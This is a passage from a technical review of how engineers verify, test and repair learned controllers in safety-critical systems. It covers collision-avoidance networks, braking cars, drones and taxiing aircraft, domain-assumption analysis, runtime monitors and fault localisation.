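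Checking this for the nine VerticalCAS networks took 42,032 queries and 11 hours. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of the queries, or 9.4%, most often where the network's output was "clear of conflict". Some may be false alarms, because Julian and colleagues enlarged the unsafe regions to give them the straight edges Reluplex requires and assumed the worst-case closing speed for the aircraft. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes the restriction to straight-edged regions as a severe limit on the whole approach.

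Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, removed that limit. They start from a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are allowed in each state, together with a proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe forever. They illustrate it with a car following another. The envelope always allows full braking, but allows acceleration only when the gap and speeds leave enough room. What remains to be shown about the network is

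(the state is one the proof covers) → (the network's action is one the envelope allows).

This is an open-loop property, but the proof about the envelope shows that, given the equations of motion, satisfying it prevents collisions. In the notation D, S ⊢ R, D is the equations of motion, S is the property and R is the absence of collisions. The software approximates curved regions with straight edges, then checks each apparent counterexample exactly.

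For VerticalCAS, they used the envelope that Jeannin's group had proved safe and considered intruders in level flight. The networks were safe after two of the eight previous advisories, "do not climb" and "do not descend". After each of the other six, the software found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the ownship was climbing on the system's earlier advice when the network reversed the advice to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. With climbing or descending intruders, the team found counterexamples even after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The analysis left out "clear of conflict" outputs.

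These counterexamples can start in any state from which the envelope guarantees a safe way out, even one the networks would never reach in flight. This helps explain how *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) could report closed-loop proofs of safety for VerticalCAS and for HorizontalCAS, a similar system that advises turns. The HorizontalCAS proof also assumed fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. When Bak and Tran tried these speeds on the ACAS Xu networks, they proved the rounded version safe in about a minute, but the same networks were unsafe when the speeds could vary over the full range.

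### Wider tests and newer tools

Testing only a narrow range of starting conditions can also produce reassuring results. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested the ACAS Xu networks in ten closed-loop encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, which requires only five of the 45 networks. In each encounter, the ownship could start anywhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 feet, with the speeds and headings fixed. Two verification tools proved all ten safe, one in an average of 172 seconds per encounter and the other in about 39 hours. These proofs are compatible with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because the dangerous starting conditions may lie outside the ten that were tested.

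In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The easiest varies only the intruder's starting position, and the hardest also varies its heading and speed and the ownship's speed. They provided two models of how the aircraft move. One is the simple model with instant turns, and the other is a 16-variable simulation of an F-16 that includes engine lag and in which the aircraft must bank to turn. They also suggested variants with position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second.

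Their published runs use only the simple model, but some let the intruder turn instead of flying straight. On the hardest benchmark, with the aircraft at the same altitude, about 8 in a million random encounters ended in a near mid-air collision when the intruder flew straight. When it held a constant turn, the figure rose to between 411 and 599 in a million, depending on the turn. Dropping the favourable assumption of straight flight therefore made near mid-air collisions at least 50 times as frequent. Some of these may not be the networks' fault, since a fast intruder that turns towards a slow aircraft may be impossible to avoid. In 2023 Sheikhi and Bak thought that existing tools could not fully verify the hardest benchmark.

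Tools have continued to improve. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a new closed-loop verifier, and one of its test problems is an oscillating mechanical system whose controller has 300 neurons, as many as a single ACAS Xu network. But that problem starts from a region only 0.1 units wide in each of four variables and lasts 20 steps. The ACAS Xu problem covers almost every speed and direction, lasts up to several minutes and switches between networks.

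Christensen and colleagues remove the compression errors instead of searching for their consequences. Their "Safety Net" compares a network with the table at every grid point and stores the correct entry wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system uses the stored entry if there is one and the network otherwise. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, so the list of corrections stayed small, and for HorizontalCAS the whole system took up almost a thousandth of the table's space.

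They call the outputs 100% correct, meaning that the outputs match the table at every grid point. If the table contains an advisory that leads to a collision, the Safety Net will reproduce it. Their HorizontalCAS table also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, so it excludes encounters like those in which a slow aircraft turned into the path of a fast one.

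## How are false domain assumptions found?

Sheikhi and Bak could drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight because they knew they had made it. Many domain assumptions are less visible. For example, a simulator's programmers may have fixed tyre grip at its dry-road value.

Researchers look for false domain assumptions by changing the simulated world until the requirement fails, by working backwards from the requirement to what must be true of the world, or by comparing the assumptions with measurements.

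### The smallest change that breaks the requirement

A simulator contains numbers that its programmers chose, such as the friction of the road and the mass of the car. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, treat these numbers as parameters and ask how far they can move before a trained policy violates its requirement. The expected values are δ₀, and any other values δ are a deviation. Mᵟ is the simulated system with parameters δ, π is the policy and φ is the requirement, written in signal temporal logic. The policy tolerates δ if

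Mᵟ ‖ π ⊨ φ,

which means that every run that can occur when π controls Mᵟ has a robustness value of zero or more. A single bad run is enough to fail, however unlikely it is. The policy's tolerance is the largest set of deviations that it tolerates.

Computing that whole set is intractable for a neural network in a complicated simulator, so Zhang and colleagues look for the nearest counterexample instead. If Γ(Mᵟ, π, φ) is the lowest robustness value over all runs, the problem is to

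minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ subject to Γ(Mᵟ, π, φ) < 0.

In requirements engineering terms, δ₀ is part of the domain assumptions D, and the solution is the nearest alternative to D under which the requirement R fails. The problem does not involve a specification S, so it suits a learned controller for which nobody wrote one.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s when it brakes fully 20 metres from a pedestrian, and the only parameter is its deceleration, expected to be 7 m/s². The car needs about 5.6 m/s² to stop in time, so the smallest change that causes a collision is a drop of about 1.4 m/s². The learned policy that brakes at just over 16 metres needs nearly the full 7 m/s², so it can tolerate almost no drop.

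A second parameter is the delay between the command and the braking. With a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² and no delay, the car that brakes 20 metres from the pedestrian stops in 17.3 metres. With 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, it stops in 19.1 metres. With both deviations, it needs 20.3 metres and hits the pedestrian at 2 m/s. A tester who changed only one parameter at a time would miss this collision.

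Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest deviation in two layers:

1. The upper layer picks a batch of deviations.
2. For each one, the lower layer sets up the simulator with those parameters and runs an ordinary falsification, looking for the run with the lowest robustness value.
3. The upper layer scores each deviation by whether it caused a violation and how close it is to δ₀.
4. It keeps the best deviation so far and uses the scores to pick the next batch.

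Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that tries random candidates around its current best guess and then moves the guess towards those that scored well.

Existing falsification tools can search in one layer by minimising the sum of a deviation's distance and its robustness value, but this can select the wrong deviation. A deviation at distance 0.1 with a robustness value of −0.01 scores 0.09, while one at distance 0.3 with a robustness value of −0.5 scores −0.2. The search therefore selects the second, although the designer would rather know about the nearer one.

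The team also tried giving the upper layer a hint based on how similar the worst run under a deviation is to the worst run under δ₀. Policies tend to overfit to their training parameters, so a low similarity suggests that a violation is near, even where the robustness value has hardly changed.

One test system, CarRun, is a simulated four-wheeled car that has to drive between two boundary lines without exceeding a speed limit. Its two parameters multiply the effect of the steering and speed commands, to represent actuators that respond more or less strongly than the designers expected. The policy kept the car between the lines with the expected multipliers, but drove erratically and crossed a line with other multipliers.

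The team ran each method three times on six systems, with up to 10,000 simulations per run. The table gives the normalised distance of the nearest violation each method found, so lower is better.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
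| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

Two layers did better than one wherever a comparison was possible, though the difference for the water tank is too small to mean much with only three runs. The hint helped in four systems and hurt in two. Every figure is an upper limit, because the search may have missed a nearer violation.

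Zhang and colleagues concentrate on small deviations from δ₀ because they expect these to occur more often. That is plausible for a slightly misadjusted steering motor, but not for the weather. The drop from 7 to 4 m/s² on a wet road is more than twice the smallest drop that causes a collision, and it happens whenever it rains. Distance from δ₀ is therefore a poor substitute for data on how often each condition occurs.

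### Perturbing a delivery drone

Testers can also vary the world in coarse steps, without looking for a minimum. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL-STPA* with a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They began with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. One resulting requirement was that the drone stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. They trained a policy for 20 million steps, tested how well it flew around a single tree in still air, and repeated the test with wind or with more trees.

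| Obstacle | Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

The drone's task in each run was to reach a point on the far side of the obstacle, which is different from meeting the separation requirement. The paper reports that even in still air with one tree, where the drone completed the task in all 20 runs, it came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, this policy has no tolerance to measure because it already violates the requirement at δ₀.

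The team's earlier slides, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), give the same rates of 100%, 90% and 55%, but describe the 100% condition as "minimum separation maintained" and the 55% condition as "heavy wind". The paper is more detailed and probably more reliable. It calls 9 metres per second "medium wind" and reports a 40% success rate in heavy wind of 18 metres per second.

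Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy where obstacles resemble those in training and the wind does not exceed 4.5 metres per second. The success rates partly support this conclusion, but the drone broke the separation requirement even in the easiest condition. According to the slides, adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, but the success rate does not show whether the retrained drone kept its distance.

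### Working backwards to the weakest assumption

Engineers can calculate what has to be true for the requirement to hold, instead of trying one altered world after another. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems in which a neural network interprets camera images and a conventional controller acts on the result. It splits the system into M₁, the controller and the physical dynamics, and M₂, the camera and the network. Engineers can model M₁ precisely, but M₂ is much harder to model because the network is large and its images depend on light and weather.

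They use a form of argument called assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Then

if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

P is the requirement, and A is what the controller's designers assume about perception. The algorithm produces the weakest A, meaning that a perception system satisfies A if and only if the whole system meets P.

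The calculation runs backwards from failure, like Bak and Tran's search for collisions:

1. Check that M₁ meets the requirement when perception is perfect, and fix it if it does not.
2. Describe M₁ as a finite set of states with transitions between them, including an error state for each way of violating the requirement.
3. Mark as errors all states from which M₁ can reach an error without receiving another estimate from the network, because by then nothing the network reports can help.
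4. Merge states that look identical from outside M₁, and count a merged state as an error if any of its members is one.
5. Delete the errors. The sequences of estimates that remain are the weakest assumption.

One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a photograph how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. The requirement is that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the line and turns no more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest version of the model divides the position into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three (left, straight and right), so the network can give nine different estimates.

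Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right. It must turn left immediately or it will leave the taxiway. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left: the correct one and two wrong ones, "right-hand band, pointing straight" and "centre band, pointing right". The assumption therefore allows all three. If the network estimates that the aircraft is in the centre band and pointing straight, the controller goes straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

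This lets testers measure how often the network's estimates are safe, which is a better measure than accuracy. The team ran the network on 11,108 images and measured how often it confused one band with another. One version of the network estimated position correctly 60.2% of the time when the aircraft was in the right-hand band, and heading correctly 51.6% of the time when the aircraft pointed right. Their model treats the two errors as independent, so when both conditions hold, the network gets both estimates right only 31% of the time. Including the two harmless mistakes, 74% of estimates are safe, and the other 26% lead directly to a violation.

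Nobody can prove that the network satisfies the assumption on every possible image. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use the assumption as a monitor that stops the system when a sequence of the network's estimates violates it. The monitor needs no independent measurement of the aircraft's position, because the model starts with the aircraft in the centre and pointing straight, each estimate determines a steering command, and each command determines the next position. After one right turn, for example, the monitor accepts only estimates that cause a left turn.

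With the monitor in place, a model checker (a program that examines all possible behaviours of a model) confirmed that the modelled aircraft never violated the requirement. However, as the taxiing distance grows, the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 1. It does so more slowly when the network is more accurate.

The method assumes that M₁ is correct. If the taxiway is icy and a left turn does not straighten the aircraft, the monitor's calculations are wrong and its guarantee no longer holds. The model of M₁ also grows quickly as the bands become finer. With 101 bands for position and still only three for heading, it had 92,709 states and the computation took 82 seconds, although the assumption itself had only 301 states.

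More recent work describes perception by numerical limits on its error. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let the limit depend on the system's state, since a camera may be accurate in one position and inaccurate in another. They obtain the limits with conformal prediction, which uses errors measured on sample data to set a limit that new errors will stay below with a chosen probability. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, their limits gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods.

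With a worst-case limit on perception error, a safety proof no longer needs a model of the camera and the network. But finding that limit may itself require strong assumptions, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives the example of a network that misplaces the lane in fog, causing a controller that is safe with perfect perception to drive out of the lane. A limit based on data from clear days would not hold in fog.

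### Inferring assumptions from test runs

Engineers can also infer an assumption from the results of tests. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, describe a tool called EPIcuRus that does this for components modelled in Simulink, a widely used program for designing control systems. The tool is useful when a component meets its requirement for some inputs and violates it for others. It repeats three steps:

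1. Generate test inputs, simulate the component and label each test as a pass or a fail.
2. Learn a condition on the inputs that separates the passes from the failures.
3. Ask a model checker to prove that the component meets the requirement whenever the condition holds. If the proof fails, run more tests and learn again.

Such a condition should be sound, meaning it guarantees the requirement, and informative, meaning it excludes as few inputs as possible. These aims conflict. The braking car, with deceleration a and delay t, stops in time if 15t + 225/(2a) ≤ 20. An early version of EPIcuRus used decision trees, which can only compare one variable at a time with a constant, so it might have learned "a is at least 6.5 and t is at most 0.17". This is sound, but it excludes a car with a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.25 seconds, which would also stop in time.

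The newer version uses genetic programming, which recombines and mutates formulas and can use several variables in one condition. It found a sound assumption in 31 of 32 test cases, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search.

In one case, the attitude controller of the satellite ESAIL had to command almost no torque around one axis when the satellite was already pointing almost exactly in the right direction. When tested in isolation, the controller violated this requirement for some inputs. The researchers and the satellite's engineers had worked out by hand that the requirement holds if a ten-term expression, built from the satellite's rotation speeds and the momentum of its reaction wheels, stays between −1 and 1. EPIcuRus could learn conditions close to this one, but the model checker could neither prove nor refute the hand-derived condition. When the team required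 a proof, EPIcuRus took about six hours and produced a simpler condition.

The model checker could not load the full satellite model, which has 2,817 blocks. A large neural network would probably cause the same problem, and only the tests would then support a learned condition.

This method produces a condition under which the component works, but someone still has to check whether the condition holds. For the braking car, EPIcuRus might correctly report that the deceleration must be at least 5.6 m/s², but the car may not be able to brake that hard on a wet road. Gaaloul and colleagues regard failures outside the condition as spurious. This is right if the rest of the satellite can never produce the inputs that cause them, but otherwise excluding those inputs hides a real fault.

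### Comparing assumptions with measurements

Domain assumptions often become false when somebody changes the hardware. Nguyen, Hoque and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches*, cite the recall of 1.5 million Honda vehicles after the company improved a transmission bearing without updating the control software. Nobody identified the problem for five years. They also cite Ariane 5 flight 501, which failed because its software came from Ariane 4 and relied on that rocket's lower thrust.

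Their tool, Hynger, records the signals that enter and leave the blocks of a Simulink model during a simulation. Another program, Daikon, compares the recordings with templates such as "x is always between a and b" or "y = ax + b" and lists the statements that were true throughout. These statements are candidate invariants. If a candidate invariant for a physical quantity allows values that the written specification forbids, the tool reports a possible mismatch. (The formal definition in the paper runs this implication the other way, but the examples all use it as described here.)

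Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate this on a power converter that turns 100 volts into about 48. Its controller switches the source on when the output falls too low and off when it rises too high. The specification requires the output to stay within 5% of 48 volts, or between 45.6 and 50.4. They then changed the source, the sampling rate or the circuit and left the controller as it was:

| Change | Inferred output range (V) | Within 45.6–50.4 V? |
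|---|---|---|
| None | 46.559–50.203 | yes |
| Source raised from 100 to 120 V | 46.804–51.118 | no |
| Sampling rate halved to 30 kHz | 45.853–51.091 | no |
| Resistance raised from 6 to 8 ohms | 46.964–50.405 | no |
| Inductance cut from 2.65 to 0.65 mH | 47.141–50.074 | yes |

In this comparison, the output range is closer to a requirement than to a domain assumption. The "no" in the second row shows that R fails but not why. The specification also contains the assumption that the source voltage stays near its initial value. Comparing this assumption with the recorded voltage would have pointed to the cause.

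Hynger works without information about what happens inside a block, so engineers could apply the same idea to a neural network and its simulator. If they recorded the braking car's training runs and ran Daikon on them, it might report that full braking always decelerates the car at 7 m/s². The simulator's programmers may never have written this assumption down, but once Daikon has listed it, a few measurements on a wet test track would show that it is false.

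Candidate invariants describe only the recorded runs. When the team tested a function that sums a list of numbers, using only lists of 100 numbers, Daikon reported that the length was always 100. Daikon also handles few nonlinear relations by default, and it cannot check the timing conditions that signal temporal logic expresses. Recording everything is also slow. Simulation and inference together took 7 to 673 times as long as simulation alone.

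### Monitoring assumptions in operation

A monitor makes the comparison while the system is running. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, add a monitor to robots whose strategies come from a formula of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the task succeeds". If an assumption is false, this formula is true whatever the robot does, as with Parnas and Madey's condition, so the strategy no longer guarantees that the task succeeds.

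In their example, a robot has to get from an assembly area to a loading area without entering a region that contains an obstacle. The obstacle is in the walkway, and the user has stated that it does not move, so the strategy sends the robot through the aisle. Before the robot sets off, the obstacle moves into the aisle. At each step, the monitor checks the previous state, the robot's action and the new state against every written assumption, and it detects that the obstacle has moved. The software then relaxes the assumption that the obstacle does not move and looks for a route through the walkway. The next section discusses this kind of repair.

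Detecting a false assumption helps only if there is still time to act. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify, for each monitored condition, the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event.

For the braking car, the main difficulty is detecting the false assumption in time. If the monitor measures the deceleration on a wet road only when full braking begins, 20 metres from the pedestrian, it will correctly detect that the assumed 7 m/s² is false, but too late to prevent the collision. The monitor must detect this earlier, perhaps from a rain sensor or from slight wheel slip in ordinary driving. Using these signals requires a further domain assumption that the road ahead is as slippery as the road the car has just covered.

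*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that monitors can fail through incomplete coverage, stale information or wrong thresholds, and that safety margins can shrink gradually without any single event that counts as a failure. A robot's safety margins may be shrinking in this way if it has to replan more and more often.

Some assumptions are hard to monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that not every verified property can be monitored while the system is running. One reason, according to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), is that many systems now act directly on a network's internal representation of an image. Such a system may never compute an object's position, so a monitor has no number to check against a condition like "the obstacle stays in the walkway".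 The paper proposes a way to state and monitor conditions on the representations instead.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) monitors a barrier certificate instead of individual assumptions. The certificate is a proof-like function that marks a boundary between safe and unsafe states that the system should not be able to cross. If a network learned this function in one environment, it may be wrong in another, for example when a warehouse changes its floor plan while a drone is flying there. The method raises an alarm when observations count against the certificate and gives a statistical guarantee on false alarms. Engineers can set it to be cautious early on or to react faster. The guarantee does not cover missed alarms, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm.

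### Assumptions that nothing represents

All of these methods work only if someone has represented the relevant part of the world. Suppose every pedestrian in the driving simulator stands still. No value of the friction or delay parameters will show what happens when one steps off the kerb. EPIcuRus could not generate a limit on walking speed, because its grammar would contain no variable for it. A monitor could detect a moving pedestrian only if the car had a sensor that measured movement and an engineer had written down the assumption that pedestrians stand still.

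Broad parameters let testers find the effects of causes they have not imagined, as long as those effects change a quantity the testers vary. For example, a tester who varies the deceleration does not need to think of rain, because rain, ice, oil and worn tyres all affect it. Similarly, CarRun's steering multiplier covers any fault that makes the steering respond too strongly or too weakly.

Varying a controller's inputs would not reveal the false assumption in van Lamsweerde's handbrake example. The controller releases the handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the speed rises only when the driver wants to start driving. A tester could try every pattern of engine speed and confirm that the handbrake releases whenever the speed rises, but no variable in the controller or its sensors represents what the driver wants. Obstacle analysis found the fault, but only because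 somebody thought of the air conditioner, which can also raise the engine speed.

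## How is the fault located and repaired after a violation?

When a test ends in a collision, engineers have a recording and a failed requirement, but these do not show what to repair. The engineers could retrain the controller, rewrite its specification, correct an assumption about the road, or conclude that no controller could have met the requirement. Repairing the wrong part leaves the cause in place and may hide it.

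### Three verdicts on each run

Engineers can narrow down the fault by judging the same run separately against the domain assumptions D, the specification S and the requirement R. The controller's log is enough to judge S, but judging D and R requires independent measurements of the world.

In the table, D means that full braking slows the car by at least 7 m/s², S means that the car is braking fully by the time it is 20 metres from the pedestrian, and R means that it does not hit them. The car travels at 15 m/s unless the example gives another speed.

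| D | S | R | Example | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | holds | 7 m/s², brakes at 20 m | no fault visible |
| holds | holds | fails | the same at 18 m/s | the argument from D and S to R is invalid |
| fails | holds | fails | 4 m/s², brakes at 20 m | an assumption was false |
| holds | fails | fails | 7 m/s², brakes at 12 m | the controller is at fault |
| holds | fails | holds | 7 m/s², brakes at 18 m | S may be stricter than needed |
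| fails | holds | holds | 6 m/s², brakes at 20 m | D is false, but a margin absorbed the error |
| fails | fails | holds | 6 m/s², brakes at 19 m | two faults and a narrow escape |
| fails | fails | fails | 4 m/s², brakes at 18 m | correct one fault at a time and rerun |

A run in which the domain assumptions D and the specification S hold but the requirement R fails is a counterexample to D, S ⊢ R. One such run refutes the argument, which no number of successful runs can prove. If D is false, the run doesn't test the argument, so an engineer who corrects the assumption may then find that the reasoning was wrong too.

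Runs without a collision are also worth examining. If a car stops in time although its brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the run reveals a false assumption that a test report listing only violations of R would omit. The car that brakes at 18 metres on a good road stops with nearly 2 metres to spare, but this doesn't justify relaxing S to 18 metres. At 6 m/s² the car needs 18.75 metres, so the extra distance protects the pedestrian against a small error in D.

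When D and S both fail, engineers can correct one of them in the simulator and rerun the test. For example, the car that brakes at 18 metres on the wet road decelerates at 4 m/s² and hits the pedestrian at 9 m/s. On a dry road, it would have stopped in time. On the wet road with braking from 20 metres, as specified, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 8 m/s. The false assumption therefore caused the collision, and the late braking made it slightly worse. If the car had braked at 12 metres, neither correction alone would have prevented a collision, so both faults would need repair. If R still fails after both corrections, the argument is also invalid.

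A policy trained on rewards usually has no S, so engineers have only the verdicts on D and R. If D holds and R fails, the policy is unsafe in conditions it was supposed to handle, but either the reward or the training could be at fault. To find out which, engineers can compare the reward the policy earns over many such approaches with what a safer policy would have earned. If the safer policy would have earned less, the reward is at fault, and if it would have earned more, the training failed to find it. Engineers can also write a specification for one component, for example that the detector reports every pedestrian within 40 metres, and judge that component with the full table.

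### From one failure to a general condition

A failed run describes one pedestrian on one street at one moment. To repair more than that single case, engineers need the general condition behind it. Obstacle analysis, the method that exposed the handbrake fault, gives them a systematic way to look for one. van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, define a condition O as an obstacle to a goal G, given the known facts about the domain (Dom), if

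O, Dom ⊨ ¬G and O, Dom ⊭ false.

The sign ⊨ means "entails" here. The left formula means that G fails whenever O occurs. The right one requires O to be consistent with what engineers know, so they do not waste time on impossible conditions.

To find obstacles, engineers negate the goal and work backwards through the domain facts to conditions that would make the negation true. They continue until the conditions are specific enough for an expert to judge how likely they are. For example, engineers might assume that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it moves along the runway. If they know that wheels turn only when they are down, not blocked and not aquaplaning, the corresponding obstacles are wheels still up, blocked wheels and aquaplaning.

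A set of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs. In the aircraft example, completeness also depends on the fact that wheels turn when they are down, unblocked and not aquaplaning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness is always relative to what people know about the domain. Engineers who had never heard of aquaplaning could list only the other two obstacles and, from their mistaken beliefs, prove the list complete.

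They tried the method on London's computerised ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992. The obstacles they derived covered the problems that had occurred and many that had not. But they built their model of the system's goals from the official inquiry into those failures, so this is weak evidence that the method would have predicted them.

Their paper also lists ways to deal with an obstacle. Applied to the car that cannot stop in time on a wet road, the main ones might look like this:

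| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevent the obstacle | limit the speed to 12.5 m/s on wet roads, where the car then stops in 19.5 m |
| Give the task to another agent | have a human drive in the rain |
| Change the domain | resurface crossings with high-grip asphalt |
| Make the obstacle rarer | replace worn tyres sooner |
| Soften the consequences | fit a bumper that does less harm |
| Weaken the goal | promise to avoid collisions only on dry roads |
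| Do nothing | accept the risk |

van Lamsweerde and Letier leave the choice to an analysis of risks and costs. They reserve doing nothing for obstacles without significant consequences, which rules it out here.

### A repair loop for learned components

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, adapt obstacle analysis to systems with learned components. Their framework, REAL, is a loop:

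1. Engineers write a grammar that defines which combinations of people, surroundings and behaviour can make up a test scenario. An evolutionary algorithm combines them and favours scenarios that cause collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking.
2. A simulator runs each scenario. A violation of R counts as a *valid* failure if the scenario meets stated conditions of admissibility, such as physical plausibility and the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). Otherwise it is *spurious*.
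3. Engineers group the valid failures into obstacles, such as "the pedestrian is too small in the image".
4. They repair the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirements, and search again.

The admissibility conditions should describe where people will drive the car, which may well include places where D is false. If someone copied the assumption "full braking gives at least 7 m/s²" into them, every collision on a wet road would count as spurious and the engineers would never see it.

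REAL also uses S more broadly than requirements engineers usually do, to mean the system as built, including the training data, trained model, decision thresholds and control logic. When D and this S fail to ensure R, the controller may have broken its specification or followed a bad one. Engineers still need a separate specification for each component to tell which happened.

The team tried REAL on a simulated car with two components. A neural network, YOLOv5s, detects pedestrians in camera images, and a written rule applies the brakes when it reports one nearby with enough confidence. Detection was inconsistent in 25 baseline runs that varied the pedestrian, clothing, direction and place. The team then changed one factor at a time, with 15 runs for each combination of distance, direction and type of pedestrian, and five runs for each type in 50% fog. The network consistently failed to detect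 children with enough confidence to trigger braking. It detected adults fairly reliably, with occasional late braking in bright clothing or fog.

If the child was in plain view, D held, the detector broke its specification and R failed, so the learned component was at fault. The team tried five repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detector, YOLOv5m | accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking and continued violations at short distances |
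| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | collisions in the previously failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog up from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | confidence up by less than 5%; failures with children and in fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | child collisions down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
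| Explicit limits on visibility, delay and guarantees | no measured effect |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. But a car at 15 m/s travels only 2.4 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Unless the delay grew elsewhere in the system, something else probably contributed.

The result for the 1,000 examples is the most impressive, but the paper does not report the number of runs behind it. The examples also came from a data set made with CARLA, the simulator the team used for testing, whereas the original training used COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how children look in CARLA, which would not help on a real street.

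Cautious braking changed the written rule around the network but not the network itself. This is attractive because engineers can read the new rule and predict its effect. But a car that brakes at 30% confidence will also brake for more things that are not pedestrians, and the paper does not report how often it did. Unnecessary braking was already one of the two main failures of the first version, and it became more frequent when the team changed the detector and its thresholds to miss fewer children. Fixing one kind of failure can cause another, so engineers have to repeat the runs that passed as well as those that failed. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that the loop is not guaranteed to settle.

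All the evidence comes from one simulator and one learned component. No comparison group made the same repairs without REAL, and the team says the results do not isolate the framework's effect. More training data and a cautious rule would presumably have helped however they were chosen. The experiments do show that repairs at different layers can have very different effects on the same obstacle. The team also grouped the failures by hand, which would be slow with thousands of them. They suggest clustering similar runs automatically, and they cite *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, by Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, for a way to derive candidate obstacles from successful and failed runs.

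### Finding the component responsible

Full driving software is harder to diagnose than a car with two components because it has separate components for perception, prediction, localisation, planning and control, which exchange thousands of messages a minute. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) automate the search for the faulty component by asking what would have happened if a component had worked perfectly.

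The simulator holds the true position and future path of every object, so it can supply the output that ideal perception, prediction or localisation would have produced. Ideal control moves the car exactly along the planned path. No ideal planner exists, so the tool first makes all the other components ideal and reruns the scenario. If the violation still occurs, the tool attributes the fault to the planner. If the violation disappears, the tool makes one component ideal at a time until it finds one whose replacement prevents the violation. A binary search then finds the last message that would have prevented the violation if it had been correct.

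The team tested the tool on eight real bugs in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Seven of the bugs were in the planner. The tool identified the right component every time, taking between 2 and 17 minutes per bug. It also identified the right component for every fault the team inserted deliberately, and the right message in all but one case.

Those tests show that the tool can find which part of the software broke its specification. But they all involved software faults, and the tool would probably give the wrong result if a domain assumption were false. Suppose the planner is designed for braking at 7 m/s² and the simulated road allows only 4. The ideal control component moves the car along the planned path regardless of tyre grip, so the collision disappears and the tool attributes the fault to control, which worked correctly. If another driver causes an unavoidable collision,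 the tool attributes the fault to the planner. Engineers should therefore check whether the domain assumptions (D) held before they use such a tool.

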